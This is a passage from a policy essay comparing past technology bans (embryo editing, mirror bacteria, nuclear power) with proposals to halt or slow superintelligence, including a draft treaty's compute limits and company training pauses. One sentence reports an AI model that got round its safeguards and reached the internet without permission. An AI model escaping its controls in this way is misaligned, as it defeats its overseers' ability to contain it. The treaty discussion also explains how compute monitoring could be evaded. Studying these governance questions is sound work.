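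In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) found relevant rules in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. None of the 96 explicitly allowed it. Most of these countries acted separately, without a worldwide treaty.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and had not reported them. China's rules at the time forbade the procedure but set no clear criminal penalty, so a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The breach led China to make implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021, but by then three children had been born with edited genes.

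Since the end of 2015, a clause in the yearly American spending law has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A House subcommittee dropped the clause in 2019, but the full committee soon restored it. A ban that needs renewal every year can evidently last a decade when few people are lobbying against it.

Opposition to embryo editing may be growing. In May 2025, three scientific and industry groups for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. That November, the Wall Street Journal reported that a start-up called Preventive had raised $30 million to research embryo editing and had looked at countries that might permit it, including the United Arab Emirates. So far the ban has done families little harm, because most couples who carry a serious hereditary disease can have a healthy child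 by screening embryos instead. If editing could safely halve a child's risk of heart disease, many more people would want it, and the ban would come under serious pressure for the first time.

### Mirror bacteria

Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such a cell, and that the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. The 38 scientists thought that building one was probably at least a decade away, and they recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

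Some of the 38 had hoped to create mirror cells but gave up that aim. They acted before any company or army had a stake in the technology, and when only a few laboratories had the skills to pursue it. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium in 2025. At the end of that year, the effort still relied on promises by scientists and funders, with no inspectors or penalties.

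The ban on mirror cells has required little sacrifice so far because scientists can make mirror-image molecules chemically instead. Such molecules could make good medicines, since the body breaks them down slowly. Deciding which earlier steps to forbid is harder. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that builds a cell's proteins, would make these medicines easier to produce but would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Scientists disagree about whether the ban should cover mirror ribosomes.

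Mirror bacteria are the clearest case of people agreeing to avoid a technology that does not exist yet. The case shows that experts can do so without waiting for a disaster. It is too early to tell whether their agreement will last, because nobody could build a mirror bacterium today even if they wanted to.

### Nuclear power

Campaigners against nuclear power wanted a future without reactor accidents or long-lived waste. Some countries have kept their bans for decades. In 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a completed reactor. Their parliament wrote the ban into constitutional law in 1999, so repealing it now takes a two-thirds majority. But Sweden dropped its ban on new reactors in 2010, and in 2025 Belgium repealed its plan to close its reactors.

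A ban on nuclear power is easy to check, because nobody can hide a power station. A country can also ban reactors without its neighbours' agreement, since the ban removes most of the risk from its own plants even if its neighbours keep theirs.

People disagree about whether such bans prevent more harm than they cause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to speed up the closure of its reactors, and it shut the last three in 2023. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that the first closures cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Most of that cost came from deaths caused by air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity. They concluded that the policy's benefits could exceed its costs only if accidents were far more likely or more harmful than the evidence suggests.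 A supporter could answer that the worst accidents are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency well.

Germany could repeal its ban on nuclear power by an ordinary vote, but that would not bring back the dismantled reactors or the engineers who have retired. A restriction that can be legally repealed can therefore still be very expensive to reverse. Hanson's objection to the long reflection, that reversibility is a matter of cost, applies to restrictions as much as to the technologies they exclude.

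### Proposals to halt or delay superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from both the left and the right.

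The conditions make this a moratorium, but nobody has said who would decide when they are met. If consensus requires nearly all experts to agree, a few persistent doubters could keep the ban in place forever. A government allowed to declare a consensus itself could lift the ban as soon as it wanted the technology.

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets out how such a ban might work. The institute, a non-profit, considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon. The draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would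 be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already public, took about four times that much computing to train. People could keep using existing models.

Inspectors would find the world's AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners used them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second and runs at half that speed, 16 of them would need two weeks to reach the level that requires approval and about four years to reach the banned level. Cheating would therefore be slow with one small cluster, but not with a hundred.

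Limits on computing alone would soon fail, because better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. A system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then build it without asking anyone. Scher and colleagues therefore propose to ban some research as well. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they expect to check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They find it encouraging that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. However, Biopreparat employed about that many people, and for well over a decade foreign governments failed to understand what they were doing. Data centres are much easier to find than laboratories, so the treaty's limits on chips look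 far easier to enforce than its limits on research.

The restrictions could last for decades. Conditions for lifting them might include several years of success in solving safety problems, agreement that the methods work, and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would lose useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and rulers could misuse the powers to track chips and researchers.

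They answer the charge that the treaty would help authoritarians by arguing that the present course is far worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. But two of them, Barnett and Scher, were less confident a few months earlier. Their *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) rated the risk of a bad lock-in as medium under both a worldwide halt and light regulation like today's, and as high only for a race by the US government to dominate AI. By those ratings, a halt would do little to reduce the danger of lasting tyranny, and the case for it rests on preventing loss of control, misuse and war. The treaty would also begin with a council of only two governments, which could change its rules.

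*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, recommends delaying AI development rather than halting it. According to Axios, several companies in several countries would keep developing AI slowly under a verified agreement, and would make public everything except the trained models. Rodriguez and Cox describe the deal as a ban on runaway intelligence explosions, meant to keep the process reversible for a decade while researchers solve safety problems. Publication would be harder to reverse than the rest of the plan, because every government would still have the companies' methods if the agreement collapsed. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's creators, told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even to people who probably won't listen.

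### Pauses by AI companies

Calls to slow AI development multiplied during 2026, including a July letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and the leading companies began to restrain themselves a little. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in September after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. But by 19 November OpenAI was offering two new models, and Anthropic and Google had new ones too, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*. A pause in training can delay later models without stopping a company from releasing ones it has nearly finished.

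On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model from that month until at least January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller experiments are continuing and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic is moving more than 100 people into work such as safety and security. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using it to help improve later models.

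Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach dangerous levels once self-improvement takes off, and six waits of 14 days total only 12 weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a longer initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Over six generations, that would add about 12 to 18 months. Whether that is enough depends on how much researchers can learn during each wait, which nobody has measured.

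Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely, and he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. He asks for a law that would require audits, place outside evaluators inside each company, and let regulators block the training of a model whose safety had not kept up with its abilities.

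OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. They want these limits because even a system with exactly the right values might, in their view, slip out of human control if nobody could understand it. The proposal is unusual for a company that builds AI because it would restrict a possible future even if engineers worked out how to give AI good values.

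OpenAI proposes to measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the company's chief scientist has admitted that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also doesn't say who would verify compliance or what the penalty for a violation would be. The same gaps were the main weaknesses of the Biological Weapons Convention. OpenAI complains that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals do the same, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). An agreement that outsiders can't check wouldn't solve that problem.

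The clear advantage of these measures over a treaty is that they have happened. But a company can end them whenever it likes, and Anthropic describes its own as experiments. They have lasted weeks, and so far they show only that a leading developer will accept a small delay while it stays near the front of the field.

### What governments have agreed

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, so the accord does not rule out any future that a signatory decides to pursue.

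In the same month, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control and Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said afterwards that both men wanted humans involved in any major military action. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and of moderate regulation, provided it would not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) quotes him as saying "Whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence.

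If the winner takes everything, each side has a strong reason to cheat on a ban. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two governments also have limited trust in each other. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

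American policy could still change. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions. The new majority could pass a bill like Khanna's, but the president could veto it, and no American law would bind China.

### When restraint lasts

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, disputes the common belief that someone will always build any technology that offers an advantage. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists many valuable things that people have largely held back from, such as human cloning, gene drives, geoengineering and much medical research. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in law and AI, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint has been more common than most people suppose. His earlier article, *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military AI?* (2019), draws on the history of nuclear weapons.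 It concludes that norms and institutions can slow the spread of a weapon even when states have strong reasons to want it, and that small communities of experts have often started such efforts.

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria are such a community, and so are many of the people now calling for limits on AI. But AI experts are divided, and many work for companies that profit from AI. The cases also differ in how tempting a breach is, how easily others would notice, and how much harm it would do.

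| Technology | Gain from breaking the ban | Chance that others notice | Harm from one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Modest for a state with better weapons | Low, since the laboratories look ordinary | Anything from a few deaths to a pandemic |
| Heritable genome editing | Small while embryo screening works | Low until somebody talks | A few children and their descendants |
| Mirror bacteria | Small at present | Fairly high while few laboratories have the skills | Possibly worldwide |
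| Nuclear power | Steady, low-carbon electricity | Almost certain | Usually none, rarely a serious accident |
| Superintelligence | Possibly enormous | High while training needs huge data centres | Possibly extinction |

Superintelligence offers the largest gain from cheating and possibly the greatest harm from a single breach. The bans on biological weapons and gene editing survived serious breaches, and people could strengthen the rules afterwards. That might not be possible after a breach of a ban on superintelligence. Such a ban has one advantage, which is that others can see large data centres, but this advantage is shrinking as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed. This is a reason to negotiate sooner, but also to doubt that an agreement reached today would still work in twenty years.

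### What the record leaves out

Any list of past cases is distorted, because some outcomes are easier to see than others. Suppose that people openly banned 20 dangerous technologies, half of them successfully, and quietly dropped another 50 before anyone needed a ban. A historian who finds all ten failed bans, five of the successful ones and none of the dropped technologies will conclude that restraint fails two times in three, when the true figure is one in seven.

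The bias can also run the other way, making restraint look more successful than it was. Someone who judged the Biological Weapons Convention in 1985 could have counted it as a success, because the Soviet programme was still secret. Many abandoned technologies may simply have been too expensive or not very useful. Giving up a nuclear-powered aeroplane that would hardly have worked is weak evidence that people could give up something that offered them great wealth and power. AI Impacts tries to deal with this by looking for cases with strong incentives to build the technology, but estimating the value of something nobody built takes a lot of guesswork.

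Even a perfect list of cases would cover too short a period to settle the larger arguments. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force for about fifty years. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 61% chance of surviving that long, and one with a 0.01% chance has a 99.5% chance, so fifty years of survival is only weak evidence of which kind of ban it is. Over a thousand years, the weaker ban would almost certainly collapse, while the stronger one would have about a 90% chance of lasting. The cases therefore don't show whether a restriction would hold for as long as Bostrom or Forethought would need it to, or whether it would become as permanent as Caplan fears.

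Most of these bans also targeted harms that people already recognised. The effects of plague were well known in 1972, and opponents of nuclear power could point to real accidents. Mirror bacteria are closer to an unknown danger, but scientists can still describe them and say how they would spread. None of the cases resembles an attempt to stop competition from slowly eroding what people value, or to decide which changes in motives later generations may accept. The ban on editing embryos comes nearest, and it has lasted partly because few parents have yet had much reason to want their embryos edited.
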